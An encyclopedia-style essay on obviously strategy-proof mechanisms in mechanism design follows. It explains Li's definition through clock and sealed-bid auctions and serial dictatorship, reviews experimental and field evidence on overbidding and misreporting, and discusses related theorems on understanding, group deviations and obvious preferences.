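# Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms

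## Why do people go wrong when they have a best strategy?

Obvious strategy-proofness is a concept from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with writing rules for auctions, votes, school admissions and similar procedures. Roughly, a procedure is obviously strategy-proof when every participant has a best strategy and can tell that it is best without working through what the others might do. Shengwu Li introduced the concept in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), which first circulated in 2015. Economists had known for decades how to write rules that give everyone a best strategy, and they had known at least since some auction experiments in the 1980s that people often play something else.

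### A best strategy in an auction

A mechanism is a game whose rules turn the players' actions into an outcome. In the sale of one painting, for example, the outcome is who gets the painting and what everybody pays. Economists call each bidder's private information about her preferences her type. Here her type is her value, the most she would pay. If she wins, her payoff is her value minus the price, and if she loses, it is zero. A choice rule is a function from everyone's types to an outcome, such as "the person with the highest value gets the painting and pays the second-highest value". A mechanism implements a choice rule if the designer's recommended play produces the rule's outcome for every combination of types.

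The designer does not know the types, and bidders may have reason to hide them. If the winner pays her own bid, a bidder who bids her full value cannot gain anything, so she bids less, and how much less depends on her guess about her rivals. The designer would like to remove the guessing. A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every point at which the player might have to move. A strategy *S* is weakly dominant for a player if it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other players do, that is, if *u*(*S*, *T*) ≥ *u*(*S′*, *T*) for every alternative *S′* of hers and every combination *T* of the others' strategies, where *u* is her payoff. A mechanism is strategy-proof if every type of every player has a weakly dominant strategy.

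The standard example is the second-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey analysed it in 1961, though stamp dealers had sold to collectors this way as early as 1893, as Li (2024) points out in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*. Bidding your value is weakly dominant. Let *v* be your value and *p* the highest bid among your rivals. If you win, you pay *p*, so your own bid decides only whether you win. Your best possible payoff is therefore *v* − *p* if *p* is below *v*, and zero otherwise. A bid of *v* always achieves this, because it wins when *p* is below *v* and loses when *p* is above *v*, and when they are equal, winning and losing are both worth zero. No other bid can do better against any *p*.

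Other bids can do worse. Suppose the painting is worth $40 to you and you bid $50. If the highest rival bid is $30, you win and pay $30, just as you would have with a bid of $40. If it is $60, you lose either way. Your higher bid changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, and then you win but pay more than the painting is worth to you.

### The same auction, with the price on a clock

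In an ascending clock auction, the price starts low and rises. Bidders who quit cannot return, and the last one left wins and pays the price at that point. Comparing this auction with the second-price auction requires two ways of describing a game. One is the extensive form, a tree of moves that shows who moves when and what each player knows at the time. The tree represents a player's knowledge with information sets, each of which groups together the histories she cannot tell apart when she has to move. A bidder in the second-price auction has a single information set, since she moves once and knows nothing about the other bids. A bidder in the clock auction has one for each price she might face while still in, and more if she can see her rivals drop out.

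The normal form of a game is a table that pairs each combination of complete strategies with an outcome, so it omits the order of moves. Some strategies in the clock auction are elaborate, such as "stay until two people have quit, then leave at the next multiple of ten". If bidders may use only cut-off strategies, of the form "stay until the price reaches *c*, then quit", each strategy is a single number. The bidder with the highest number wins and pays the second-highest number, so the table is the same as for the second-price auction, with quitting prices in place of bids. Vickrey called the two auctions logically isomorphic, and he used the clock version to explain why truthful bidding is best in the sealed one.

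The revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard, Roger Myerson and others established in the 1970s, extends this idea beyond auctions. Suppose any mechanism implements a choice rule in weakly dominant strategies. The designer can replace it with a form on which each person states her type, and a clerk who plays the original game for her, using the strategy that is dominant for that type. If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as before. Lying could help her only if another type's strategy would have served her better in the original game, and dominance rules that out. So whenever a choice rule has a strategy-proof mechanism, it has one in which people report their types and honesty is weakly dominant. For the clock auction, the clerk stays in until the price reaches the value the bidder reported, which gives the second-price auction.

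This makes it much easier for theorists to work out which choice rules are feasible, because they can ignore the order of moves. It also depends on treating two games with the same table as the same game. Li's 2024 survey links this to early theorists' view of mechanisms as metaphors for trade in general. On that view, nobody needed to ask whether a shopper understood the abstract game that represented her shopping. From the 1990s onwards, economists were writing actual rules for radio spectrum auctions and for the clearinghouse that assigns American medical graduates to their first jobs, and the people who had to follow those rules might well misunderstand them.

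### What people do

Outside the laboratory, nobody can check whether a bid is truthful, because nobody else knows the bidder's value. Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, solved this problem by assigning the values. They told each subject what a fictitious prize was worth to her in dollars, and the winner received that amount minus the price. The values were affiliated, meaning that a high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely, but truthful bidding was still dominant because each bidder knew her own value exactly. The experimenters randomly assigned subjects to second-price or ascending clock auctions, and each subject played the same format 30 times, with new values each time. In the sealed-bid sessions, the experimenter wrote all the bids on a blackboard after each round and posted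 the winner's profit, according to EconPort's handbook page on the experiment, *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*. In the clock sessions, the price rose in small steps at fixed intervals, and bidders knew how many others were still in.

If everyone plays the dominant strategy, the price equals the second-highest value in both formats. In the clock auctions, this happened 76 percent of the time, after a short period of learning. In the second-price auctions, it happened at most 20 percent of the time, and prices stayed too high even after 30 rounds of practice.

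In Kagel and Levin's *Independent Private Value Auctions* (1993), business and economics students in Houston bid in auctions with values drawn evenly between $0 and $28.30. In second-price auctions with five bidders, 67 percent of bids were above value, 27 percent were within five cents of it and 6 percent were below. Only 2 of 21 subjects finished a session with a run of five or more exactly truthful bids. A taste for winning is a poor explanation for the overbidding, since it should also make people stay too long in clock auctions, and after a few rounds they do not. Kagel and Levin put part of the blame on weak feedback. The winner of a five-person second-price auction lost money only about a quarter of the time, so most wins seemed to confirm that bidding high was a good idea. In a clock auction, anyone who stays past her value and wins is certain to lose money. Some earlier experiments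 had reported that subjects learned to bid truthfully under sealed bids, but those experiments prohibited bids above value, which is the mistake people mostly make.

*Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (2026) still found overbidding in second-price auctions, though its experiment was designed to study a different question. Bidders overbid in every treatment, at rates between 17 and 29 percent in the rounds where entering the auction was expensive.

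Evidence from matching systems makes it harder to attribute these mistakes to students playing for small sums. The National Resident Matching Program, the medical clearinghouse, asks graduating students to rank the hospital programs that interviewed them, then runs a version of an algorithm called deferred acceptance. A computer proposes each applicant to the first program on her list. Each program provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. The computer then proposes the rejected applicants to the next programs on their lists, and the process repeats until there are no proposals left to make. Applicants lose nothing by trying a long shot first, because a program they reach later will still take them over anyone it likes less. In its pure form, the algorithm is strategy-proof for applicants. The American version includes adjustments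 for couples that slightly weaken this property, but in simulations on five years of data, at most 9 of more than 20,000 applicants a year could have gained by misreporting.

*Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones 2016, final version 2018) reports a 2012 survey of students at 23 medical schools, taken after they had submitted their rankings and before they learned the result. Of the 561 respondents in the analysis, 17 percent said that their list was not their true order of preference. Two people reported a mistake, and 11 percent of all respondents gave "other" reasons, often a partner or a location, which suggests that some of them took "preferences" to mean only professional preferences. Rees-Jones relies mainly on the 5 percent who said they had chosen their list strategically, who are clearer cases of misreporting. Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek later gave medical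 students who had just been through the match an experimental task that used the same algorithm and real payments, and 23 percent submitted a false ranking.

Evidence from Israel does not depend on people's accounts of their own motives. Psychology departments there began admitting graduate students through deferred acceptance in 2014. Some offered places in the same program with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarships for master's students ranged from about $2,000 to about $23,000 a year. They were prestigious and carried no obligations, and nobody would see the applicants' lists, so it is hard to think of a reason to prefer the unfunded place. Yet Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found that of the 704 lists on which the question arose in 2014 and 2015, 137 (19.5 percent) either ranked the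 unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The study was published as *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2021).

Applicants might omit a place because they find long lists tiresome, but that cannot explain reversals, which appeared in 73 of the 652 lists that included both places. Lack of advice does not explain the errors either. Every email from the matching system urged applicants to rank truthfully, and a warning popped up if someone ranked only some of a program's places. The study also suggests that surveys undercount these errors, since only 29 of the 53 applicants who had made the error and later answered a telephone survey admitted to it.

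### Contingent reasoning

Kagel, Harstad and Levin suspected that people go wrong because they do not see that a bid modestly above value raises their chance of winning only when they do not want to win. This, they wrote, "is far from obvious from the sealed bid procedure". Seeing it requires contingent reasoning, which means comparing two actions case by case, for each thing the others might do.

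*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a second-price auction in which bids are whole dollars from $0 to $7, a tie for the highest bid means no sale, and the object is worth $3.50 to you. Your dominant bid is $4. To see that it beats $7, you have to notice that the two bids lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6, and that $7 then wins at a price above $3.50. Someone who does not separate the cases knows only that $7 wins more often and that the winner pays somebody else's lower bid, so $7 looks like a good bid.

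Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, tested whether this is where people go wrong. In their auction problem, a subject bids a whole number of dollars from $1 to $8 against a computer that is equally likely to bid $0.50, $4.50 or $8.50. Winning earns her $5.50 minus the computer's bid, and not winning earns her $3. Her bid matters only if the computer bids $4.50. In that case a bid of $5 or more wins and earns her $1, while a lower bid earns her $3, so bids of $4 or less dominate higher ones. The experimenters avoided the word "auction" because subjects might have assumed that the winner pays her own bid.

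Some subjects got the problem in this standard form. Others first heard what they would receive in the two cases where their bid made no difference, and then chose a bid for the remaining case. They still did not know which case would arise, so both groups faced the same uncertainty and payoffs. The rewording cut violations of dominance by about half in this problem and in two others, a vote and a choice between lotteries. The remaining violations may have other causes. For the vote and a different problem about bets on coloured balls, Esponda and Vespa also tried only telling subjects that their choice mattered just in certain cases, but this produced no statistically significant improvement. Subjects seem to have needed someone to place them in the relevant case and ask what they would do.

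People are more likely to find their best strategy when they move after the others and can see what they did. Niederle and Vespa (2023) describe the voting problem in *Cognitive Limitations*, a review of such experiments. A jar holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and a committee of one subject and two computers guesses the colour of a ball drawn from it by majority vote. One computer always votes red and the other always votes for the true colour. The subject's vote counts only if the computers disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue, so she should vote blue. About 15 percent of subjects did. When subjects could see the computers' votes first, and those votes were split, about three-quarters voted blue. When the same people then voted without seeing the computers' votes, only 20 percent got it right.

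## When is a strategy obviously dominant?

Subjects who could see the computers' votes no longer had to imagine them. Li's definition identifies strategies that a player can recognise as best without working through imagined cases. She needs to know only the worst outcome her strategy could bring and the best outcome the alternative could bring, from the point where the two first differ. If her worst outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best, the alternative can't be better, no matter which cases she compares.

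### The definition

Let *S* be a player's strategy, *S′* an alternative and *θ* her type. *S* is obviously dominant for *θ* if, for every *S′* and at every earliest point of departure *I* between *S* and *S′*,

sup *u*(*h*, *S′*, *T*, *d*, *θ*) ≤ inf *u*(*h*, *S*, *T*, *d*, *θ*).

Here *u*(*h*, *S*, *T*, *d*, *θ*) is her payoff if play starts from the history *h*, she follows *S* from then on, the others follow *T*, and the chance moves, such as a random draw, turn out as *d*. The supremum, sup, is the highest payoff she could get, or the ceiling if payoffs only approach it. The infimum, inf, is the corresponding floor. Each is taken separately over every history *h* in *I*, every *T* and every *d*, so the *T* that is best for *S′* may differ from the *T* that is worst for *S*.

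An earliest point of departure is an information set that play could reach under either *S* or *S′*, and where the two strategies choose different actions. Because players remember their own moves, the strategies must have agreed at every point where the player moved on the way there. Two strategies can have several earliest points of departure. For example, in a clock auction where bidders see each other leave, "quit at $10" and "quit at $8 if anyone has left by then, and otherwise at $9" first differ at $8 or $9, depending on whether a rival has left by $8. The inequality has to hold at both prices. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if every type of every player has an obviously dominant strategy.

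### A clock and a sealed bid

Suppose a painting is worth $10 to you, and the price on the clock rises a dollar at a time from zero. You plan to stay while the price is below $10 and quit when it reaches $10.

When the clock shows $6, the only way to depart from the plan is to quit, which gives you zero for certain. If you keep to the plan, you either win at a price of no more than $10 or quit at $10 with nothing, so the worst you can do is also zero. That is at least as good as quitting, so the inequality holds, and it holds for the same reason at every other price below $10.

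When the clock shows $10, the plan is to quit, which gives you a payoff of zero for certain. If you stay, you will either win and pay at least $10 or quit later and get nothing, so your best possible payoff is still zero.

The plan never takes you to a price above $10, so you normally have nothing to check there. The exception is an auction that opens above $10, say at $12. Quitting then gives you zero, while staying gives you zero if you leave later and a loss of at least $2 if you win, so the best outcome of the deviation again equals the worst outcome of the plan. These comparisons hold even if your rivals don't behave sensibly.

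In the second-price auction, any two bids diverge at your only information set. If you value the painting at $10, the worst outcome of bidding $10 is that somebody outbids you and your payoff is zero. The best outcome of bidding $11 is that everybody else bids zero and you get the painting for free, a payoff of $10. Since 0 is less than 10, the inequality fails, and bidding $10 is not obviously dominant. Bidding $10 would have earned the same $10 against those rivals, but the definition compares the worst outcome of bidding $10 with the best outcome of bidding $11, even though they occur against different rival bids. The comparison with a bid of $5 fails in the same way.

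The inequality can fail even when a player would lose nothing by choosing the other strategy. Suppose the painting is worth $10 to you in Zhang's whole-dollar auction, where a tie cancels the sale. Bids of $10 and $11 lead to different results only when the highest rival bid is exactly $10. A bid of $10 then ties and gets you nothing, while a bid of $11 gets you the painting for $10, so you gain zero either way. Both bids are weakly dominant, but the inequality fails between them, so neither is obviously dominant.

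### Lists and turns

A serial dictatorship assigns objects by letting people choose in a fixed order. Suppose you and two flatmates are dividing up rooms A, B and C. You choose second, and you like A best and C least.

One way to run this is to have everyone hand in a ranking at the same time. A clerk then goes down the order and gives each person the highest room on her list that is still free. Your list has no effect on which rooms are free when the clerk gets to you, and an honest list gets you the best of them, so honesty is weakly dominant. But the worst that can happen if you rank the rooms honestly is that the first person gets A and you get B, while the best that can happen if you put B above A is that the first person gets B and you get A. You prefer A to B, so the honest list is not obviously dominant.

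The third person gets whatever room remains regardless of her list, so every list is weakly dominant for her. But if she has the same tastes as you, an honest list might get her C and a reversed one might get her A, so she has no obviously dominant strategy either. Only the first person has one, since she is certain to get the room at the top of her list. If nobody knows the order in advance, nobody has one. Li makes this point for a game with a random order, where putting the second-best prize on top might get you that prize and an honest list might get you the third-best.

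Suppose the flatmates instead take turns. You see which two rooms remain and pick one. If they are A and C, picking A gives you A and picking C gives you C. Each action has only one outcome, so its best and worst outcomes are the same, and the plan "take the room you like best" satisfies the inequality whichever two rooms remain. The third flatmate has no choice. The mechanism is therefore OSP, and it produces the same assignment as the lists when everyone follows the recommended strategy.

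### How it relates to weak dominance

An obviously dominant strategy is always weakly dominant. Fix any behaviour *T* of the others and any chance moves *d*. If *S* and *S′* lead to different results, play first splits at an information set where the two choose differently, which is an earliest point of departure. From there, *S* earns at least its infimum and *S′* earns at most its supremum. Obvious dominance requires that infimum to be at least as large as that supremum, so *S* does at least as well. The second-price auction shows that the converse is false.

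In Zhang's formulation, *S* is weakly dominant if, at each point where an alternative *S′* departs from it, *S* does at least as well as *S′* against each *T* that could have led there. Both weak and obvious dominance can therefore use what a player has learned so far. To check weak dominance, she has to compare the payoffs from the two strategies one *T* at a time, but to check obvious dominance she needs only the range of payoffs from each strategy. Li uses this difference in a theorem about a player who cannot tell apart games that offer her the same possible experiences and outcomes.

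Chance moves count differently in weak dominance and obvious dominance. Li defines weak dominance by averaging over chance and then requiring the strategy to be best against everything the opponents might do, so replacing opponents with chance can create a dominant strategy. Suppose you bid in an auction where the winner pays her own bid and all your rivals are computers drawing their bids from a known distribution. You have no opponents, so whichever bid has the highest expected profit is weakly dominant. It is still not obviously dominant, because it might lose while a lower bid might win. In the inequality for obvious dominance, an unlucky draw counts the same as a hostile rival. The one exception is a public lottery that the designer holds at the very end, which can count as a single outcome that players value at its expected utility.

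Weak dominance depends only on payoffs from the start of the game, so two games with the same normal form have the same weakly dominant strategies. Their obviously dominant strategies can differ, as the clock auction and the sealed-bid auction show. Three elementary changes can together turn a game into any other with the same normal form, and Li traces the difference to one of them, which adds points where a player must choose although her choice makes no difference. The other two changes don't affect obvious dominance. One swaps the order of moves that players make without seeing each other's choice, and the other merges consecutive moves by the same player.

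Suppose the auctioneer keeps the clock running after the sale is over and goes on asking the winner whether she would stay, without telling her that she has won. The outcome doesn't change, but when the clock shows $7, a bidder no longer knows whether she has already won at $1. The best outcome of quitting is that she has, which is worth $9 to her, while the worst outcome of staying until $10 is still zero, so the inequality fails.

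For the same reason, the revelation principle breaks down. A bidder who has a clerk play the clock auction for her gets the same result, but she loses the information she would have had at each price. A designer looking for an OSP mechanism therefore cannot consider only mechanisms in which people report their types. Li offers a weaker substitute, the pruning principle. If a mechanism is OSP, it stays OSP after the designer deletes every history that no combination of types would reach under the recommended strategies. With fewer histories to consider, the best outcome of a deviation cannot get better and the worst outcome of the recommended strategy cannot get worse.

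*Group Obvious Strategy-proofness* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2025) describes a closer replacement that Andrew Mackenzie proved in 2020. Any rule with an OSP mechanism also has one in which players take turns announcing a set of types that includes their own, with each announcement narrowing the player's previous one. In a clock auction, staying in at $6 amounts to announcing "my value is above $6". Mackenzie called these round-table mechanisms, and in them strategy-proofness and obvious strategy-proofness coincide. This is because rivals hear each announcement and could respond by treating you as badly as possible if you tell the truth and as well as possible if you lie. Weak dominance requires truth-telling to be at least as good as lying even then, so it already compares the worst outcome from telling the truth with the best outcome from lying.

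### Older ideas about dominance

Shimoji and Watson (1998), in *Conditional dominance, rationalizability, and game forms*, had also defined dominance at information sets. In Li's summary, *S* conditionally dominates *S′* at an information set if it does at least as well whatever the others do, as long as their play is consistent with reaching that set. This definition uses what a bidder learns from the rising clock, but it still compares the two strategies case by case. In a second-price auction, each bidder has only one information set, so conditional dominance is the same as weak dominance, and a bid of $10 conditionally dominates a bid of $11.

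Shimoji and Watson used conditional dominance for a different purpose. They proved that repeatedly deleting conditionally dominated strategies leaves those consistent with extensive-form rationalizability, a theory of how players reason about each other's rationality as the game unfolds. Although the result of repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies can depend on the order of deletion, Chen and Micali's *The order independence of iterated dominance in extensive games* shows that under conditional dominance the order does not affect which outcomes of the game survive.

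The comparison of worst with best also has a precedent in Eric Friedman's work on decentralised computer networks. In *Learning and Implementation on the Internet*, Friedman and Shenker argue that the usual solution concepts do not apply to such networks, because users know very little about each other or the payoffs and may act at very different times. Friedman says that *S* overwhelms *S′* if the worst outcome of *S* is strictly better than the best outcome of *S′*, and that a game is O-solvable if repeatedly deleting overwhelmed strategies solves it. His *Strategic Properties of Heterogeneous Serial Cost Sharing* shows that a family of rules for dividing a shared cost among users is O-solvable.

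Auctions are not O-solvable, because O-solvability compares complete strategies in the normal form, with no points of departure. In the clock auction, if the item is worth $10 to you, "quit at $10" might earn you nothing, while "quit at $8" might win at a price near zero and earn you almost $10. Judged from the start in this way, the clock auction is no better than the sealed-bid auction. Li notes that almost none of the games that mechanism designers study are O-solvable.

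The idea that the order of moves can help players find a solution goes back at least to Glazer and Rubinstein's *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game* (1996), which considers games that a player can solve by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. The table of such a game doesn't show where to start. For each game, Glazer and Rubinstein construct a tree on which backward induction, reasoning from the last move to the first, makes the same deletions in a workable order. The revelation principle fails for their concept too. But their players have to delete other people's strategies as well as their own, so they must rely on others to reason correctly, which a player with an obviously dominant strategy doesn't need to do.

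*Local Dominance* (Catonini and Xue, 2020) relaxes the requirement by comparing single actions for players who cannot foresee the future clearly. Such a player looks at what each action could bring at the current stage, then checks only that the comparison would still hold if she continued "in the same way" after both. In an auction with alternating bids, she compares leaving now with bidding once more and leaving at her next turn. Designers can implement some choice rules under this criterion that they cannot implement in obviously dominant strategies. The two criteria coincide when everybody moves once and simultaneously, so the second-price auction fails this one too.

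### Groups

Obvious dominance is a condition on individuals, but it also protects a mechanism against some forms of collusion by making it weakly group-strategy-proof. This means that no coalition can make all its members strictly better off by departing from their recommended strategies, whatever the players' types, the outsiders' strategies and the chance moves.

Li proves that every OSP mechanism has this property. Suppose a coalition could deviate in a way that makes every member better off. Fix the outsiders' strategies and the chance moves, and let Ann be the first member to depart from the designer's recommendation. Some member must depart, or the outcome would be the same and nobody would gain. Everyone follows the recommendations until Ann's move, so play would have reached the same point without the joint deviation, and for Ann it is an earliest point of departure. The joint deviation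 gives her at most the best possible outcome of her own deviating strategy from there, whatever her partners do next. Without it, she would have got at least the worst possible outcome of her recommended strategy from there. By obvious dominance, that best outcome is no better than that worst outcome, so Ann does not gain, which contradicts the assumption.

The result can quickly rule out mechanisms. Suppose two licences are for sale. A large firm values the pair at $10 and either one alone at nothing. Two small firms each want a different licence and value it at $3. The natural extension of the second-price auction accepts the combination of bids with the highest total and charges each winner the amount by which its presence reduces what the other bidders get, measured by their bids. Truthful bidding is weakly dominant, and the large firm wins when everyone bids truthfully. But if both small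 firms bid $10, they win with a total of $20. Each pays nothing, because the other bidders would get a total of $10 with or without it. Each therefore gains $3. In any mechanism for this rule, the small firms could make the same gain by acting as if their licences were worth $10 each, so no OSP mechanism can implement the rule.

The protection covers only deviations from which every member gains under the rules of the mechanism itself. In a clock auction with two bidders, whose values are $10 and $8, the stronger bidder saves $8 if the weaker one quits at once, but the weaker one gets nothing either way. Both would gain if the winner later shared some of the savings, but Li rules out payments after the game by assuming that the mechanism describes the whole interaction. The converse of the theorem is false. Top trading cycles, a rule for exchanging houses and other indivisible goods, is weakly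 group-strategy-proof, but no OSP mechanism implements it for three or more people.

Arribillaga and colleagues asked whether applying the worst-against-best comparison directly to coalitions would be more demanding. In their definition, coalition members expect one another to carry out the joint plan under consideration. They assume the worst about outsiders if the coalition follows the recommended strategies and the best if it deviates. The recommended strategies are group obviously dominant if, for every joint deviation, at least one member finds that her worst possible outcome from following them is at least as good as her best possible outcome from the deviation. She compares the two at each earliest point of departure that play could still reach under the deviation.

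A choice rule meets the obvious-dominance standard for groups exactly when it has an OSP mechanism, and the same mechanism satisfies both standards. A single player's comparison covers everything the others might do. A coalition member knows what her partners will do, so her comparison covers only what outsiders might do, and only at points the joint plan can reach. With fewer possibilities, the worst outcome of the recommended strategy cannot get worse and the best outcome of the deviation cannot get better, so any inequality that held for her alone still holds for her as a member. Strategy-proofness in general lacks this property, since groups can manipulate many strategy-proof rules.

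## What do Li's two theorems say about understanding and trust?

To check that a strategy is obviously dominant, a player needs only the range of payoffs each strategy could bring. Li proves two theorems about why this matters, one for a player who understands the rules only in outline and one for a player who cannot check that whoever runs the mechanism is following the rules.

### Games that look the same

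Suppose you choose L or R while another player, whose move you can't see, chooses l or r. The four possible outcomes, from your most to least preferred, are A, B, C and D. Li compares two such games, which differ only in where R leads.

| | You play L | You play R |
|---|---|---|
| Matched game, other player chooses l | A | B |
| Matched game, other player chooses r | C | D |
| Crossed game, other player chooses l | A | D |
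| Crossed game, other player chooses r | C | B |

In the matched game L is weakly dominant, because it gets you A instead of B against l, and C instead of D against r. In the crossed game it isn't, because R does better against r. If you know only that L leads to A or C and that R leads to B or D, you can't tell which game you are in, so you can't work out whether L is your best move. L is not obviously dominant even in the matched game, because its worst outcome, C, is worse than R's best outcome, B.

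To extend this to games with many moves, Li defines a player's experience as the list, in order, of the information sets where she has had to move and the actions she took there. In a clock auction, an experience might be "asked at $1, stayed; asked at $2, stayed; asked at $3, quit". Two games *G* and *G′* are indistinguishable for a player if there is a one-to-one pairing of her information sets and actions in *G* with those in *G′* such that:

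1. she can have an experience in *G* exactly when she can have the matching experience in *G′*;
2. an outcome can follow a complete experience in *G* exactly when the same outcome can follow the matching experience in *G′*.

Neither condition mentions what the other players do or how likely any outcome is. Li's 2024 survey describes what a participant needs to know as a partial description of the rules: the questions she might receive, the answers she may give, and the outcomes that could follow. Most bidders knew little more than that when the US Federal Communications Commission bought back broadcasting rights from television stations in an auction that ended in 2017. The Commission's software decided whose rights to buy by solving interference problems that most bidders could not check. But an owner knew that the Commission's offer could only fall, and that she could quit at any time and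 keep her rights. That was enough for her to see that she should stay in until the offer fell below what the rights were worth to her.

In both a second-price auction and a third-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid, a bidder either gets the object for no more than her own bid or gets nothing and pays nothing. Suppose a painting is worth $10 to you, and your two rivals bid $12 and $4. In the third-price auction, a bid of $13 wins at $4 and earns you $6, while a bid of $10 loses. In the second-price auction, a bid of $13 wins at $12 and costs you $2. If you don't understand which rival's bid sets the price, you can't tell that you should bid your value. In the equilibrium of a third-price auction, bidders bid above their values. Overbidding is also the usual mistake in second-price experiments, but this doesn't show that subjects had a third-price rule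 in mind.

### The theorem about understanding

Li proves that a strategy *S* is obviously dominant in a game *G* if and only if the matching strategy is weakly dominant in every game the player cannot distinguish from *G*.

One half of the proof starts from a strategy *S* that is not obviously dominant. At some earliest point of departure *I*, a deviation *S′* then earns more in its best case than *S* earns in its worst. Li uses these two cases to build a new game, which opens with a chance move that the player never sees. On one branch, everybody plays *G* as usual. On the other, a machine moves for all the other players and for chance. The machine steers play towards *I* as in the best case for *S′*. If the player then takes the action that *S* prescribes, the machine switches to the worst case for *S*. Otherwise, it continues with the best case for *S′*. Chance picks the machine's branch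 with certainty or, in a variant, with probability close to one.

The player cannot distinguish this game from *G*, because the ordinary branch contains every experience and outcome of *G*, and everything that can happen to her on the machine's branch can also happen in *G*. But against the machine she earns less from *S* than from *S′*, so *S* is not weakly dominant in the new game.

In the second-price auction, the machine could make sure that somebody outbids you if you bid $10 and that everybody else bids zero if you bid $11. You would never detect this, because in a real second-price auction people sometimes lose with $10 and could win for free with $11.

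For the other half, suppose the match for *S* is not weakly dominant in some game *G′* that the player cannot distinguish from *G*. Then for some behaviour of the others and some chance moves, a deviation earns more in *G′* than the match for *S* does. With these held fixed, the two lines of play can split only where the player herself chooses, and that is an earliest point of departure. Since she can't distinguish the games, *G* has a matching point, and both outcomes could follow it there too. At that point in *G*, the best outcome of the deviation is better than the worst outcome of *S*, so *S* is not obviously dominant. This problem can't arise in the clock auction, because the possible outcomes of quitting and of staying are the same in every game the bidder might confuse with the real one.

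Li's player may be wrong about the rules of the game, whereas most models in behavioural game theory describe players who understand the rules but guess wrongly about one another. A player who only guesses wrongly about her rivals should still bid her value in a second-price auction, because a dominant strategy is a best response to any guess. Suppose instead that she mistakes the game for another that she can't distinguish from it, forms some belief about her rivals, and plays a best response. Her dominant strategy will be among her best responses, whichever such mistake she makes, exactly when it is obviously dominant. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, extend the theorem to players who can plan only some of their own future moves.

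### The same strategies, from axioms about preferences

Zhang and Levin (2017), in *Bounded Rationality and Robust Mechanism Design*, reach the same set of strategies without assuming that players misunderstand the game. They start from subjective expected utility theory, in which a person puts probabilities on the possible states of the world and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. In a game, a state is a combination of the other players' strategies and the chance moves, and an act is a list of what the player would get in each state.

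Five axioms lead to expected utility. The person can rank all acts consistently, she is not indifferent between everything, and her ranking of mixtures of acts satisfies independence and continuity. Under the fifth axiom, monotonicity, she likes *f* at least as much as *g* if *f* is at least as good as *g* in every state. Monotonicity requires a comparison state by state, so Zhang and Levin replace it with obvious monotonicity, under which she likes *f* at least as much as *g* if every outcome *f* could bring is at least as good as every outcome *g* could bring. They also weaken independence and continuity to rely on acts with the same result in every state.

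The slides for Zhang and Levin (2017), *Partition Obvious Preference and Mechanisms Design*, give two examples. In the first, act A yields 20 in one state and 8 in the other, while act B yields 25 and 13. B yields more in both states, but someone who sees only the range of each act's payoffs would find that B's worst payoff, 13, is lower than A's best, 20, so obvious monotonicity lets her choose either. In the second, A yields 13 or 8 and B yields 20 or 15. B's worst payoff is now higher than A's best, so she has to prefer B.

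Zhang and Levin show that a person who satisfies the weaker axioms values an act *f* at

*V*(*f*) = *α*(*f*) × (utility of the best outcome of *f*) + (1 − *α*(*f*)) × (utility of the worst outcome of *f*),

where *α*(*f*) is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from act to act. To see where it comes from, compare *f* with getting its best outcome for certain and with getting its worst outcome for certain. Obvious monotonicity places *f* between the two. By continuity, there is exactly one lottery between the best and worst outcomes that she likes as much as *f*, and *α*(*f*) is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Zhang and Levin call preferences of this kind obvious preferences. Ordinary expected-utility maximisers have them too, since an expected utility always lies between the worst and the best.

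A strategy is obviously dominant if and only if every obvious preference favours it over every deviation, at every information set the player can reach. If the worst outcome of a strategy *S* is at least as good as the best outcome of a deviation *S′*, obvious monotonicity implies that every obvious preference favours *S*. Otherwise, a person with *α*(*S*) = 0 and *α*(*S′*) = 1 judges *S* by its worst outcome and *S′* by its best, so she prefers to deviate.

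In Li's theorem, the player has ordinary preferences but may misunderstand the game, while Zhang and Levin's player can understand it and still fail to rank her options state by state. Obvious preferences also apply to any decision under uncertainty, and Zhang and Levin use them to define an equilibrium for games without dominant strategies.

Neither account predicts which mistake a person will make. Take a second-price auction for the painting worth $10 to you. The best outcome of any bid above zero is to win for free, which is worth $10. The worst outcome is zero if you bid $10, and a loss of up to $1 if you bid $11. If you put the same weight *α* on the best outcome of both bids, you have no reason to bid $11. You would overbid only if you put more weight on the best outcome of the higher bid, perhaps because a higher bid wins more often. The axioms allow this, but they equally allow underbidding.

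### How far does this justify the word "obvious"?

The theorem about understanding guarantees that a player can misunderstand a great deal about the mechanism without being led away from an obviously dominant strategy. But a strategy fails to be obviously dominant if there is even one indistinguishable game where it isn't dominant, and that game can be as far-fetched as the machine that punishes a bid of exactly $10. Real bidders may well rule that game out and still be confused about something else. So when a strategy is not obviously dominant, the theorem shows that some misunderstanding could lead a player astray, but not that people are likely to have it.

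The evidence on contingent reasoning also suggests that people are less limited than Li's player. Esponda and Vespa's subjects made fewer mistakes when the experimenters separated the cases for them. This would not have helped Li's player, because she never compares what two actions would bring in the same case. Many people seem able to make this comparison but don't do so unprompted.

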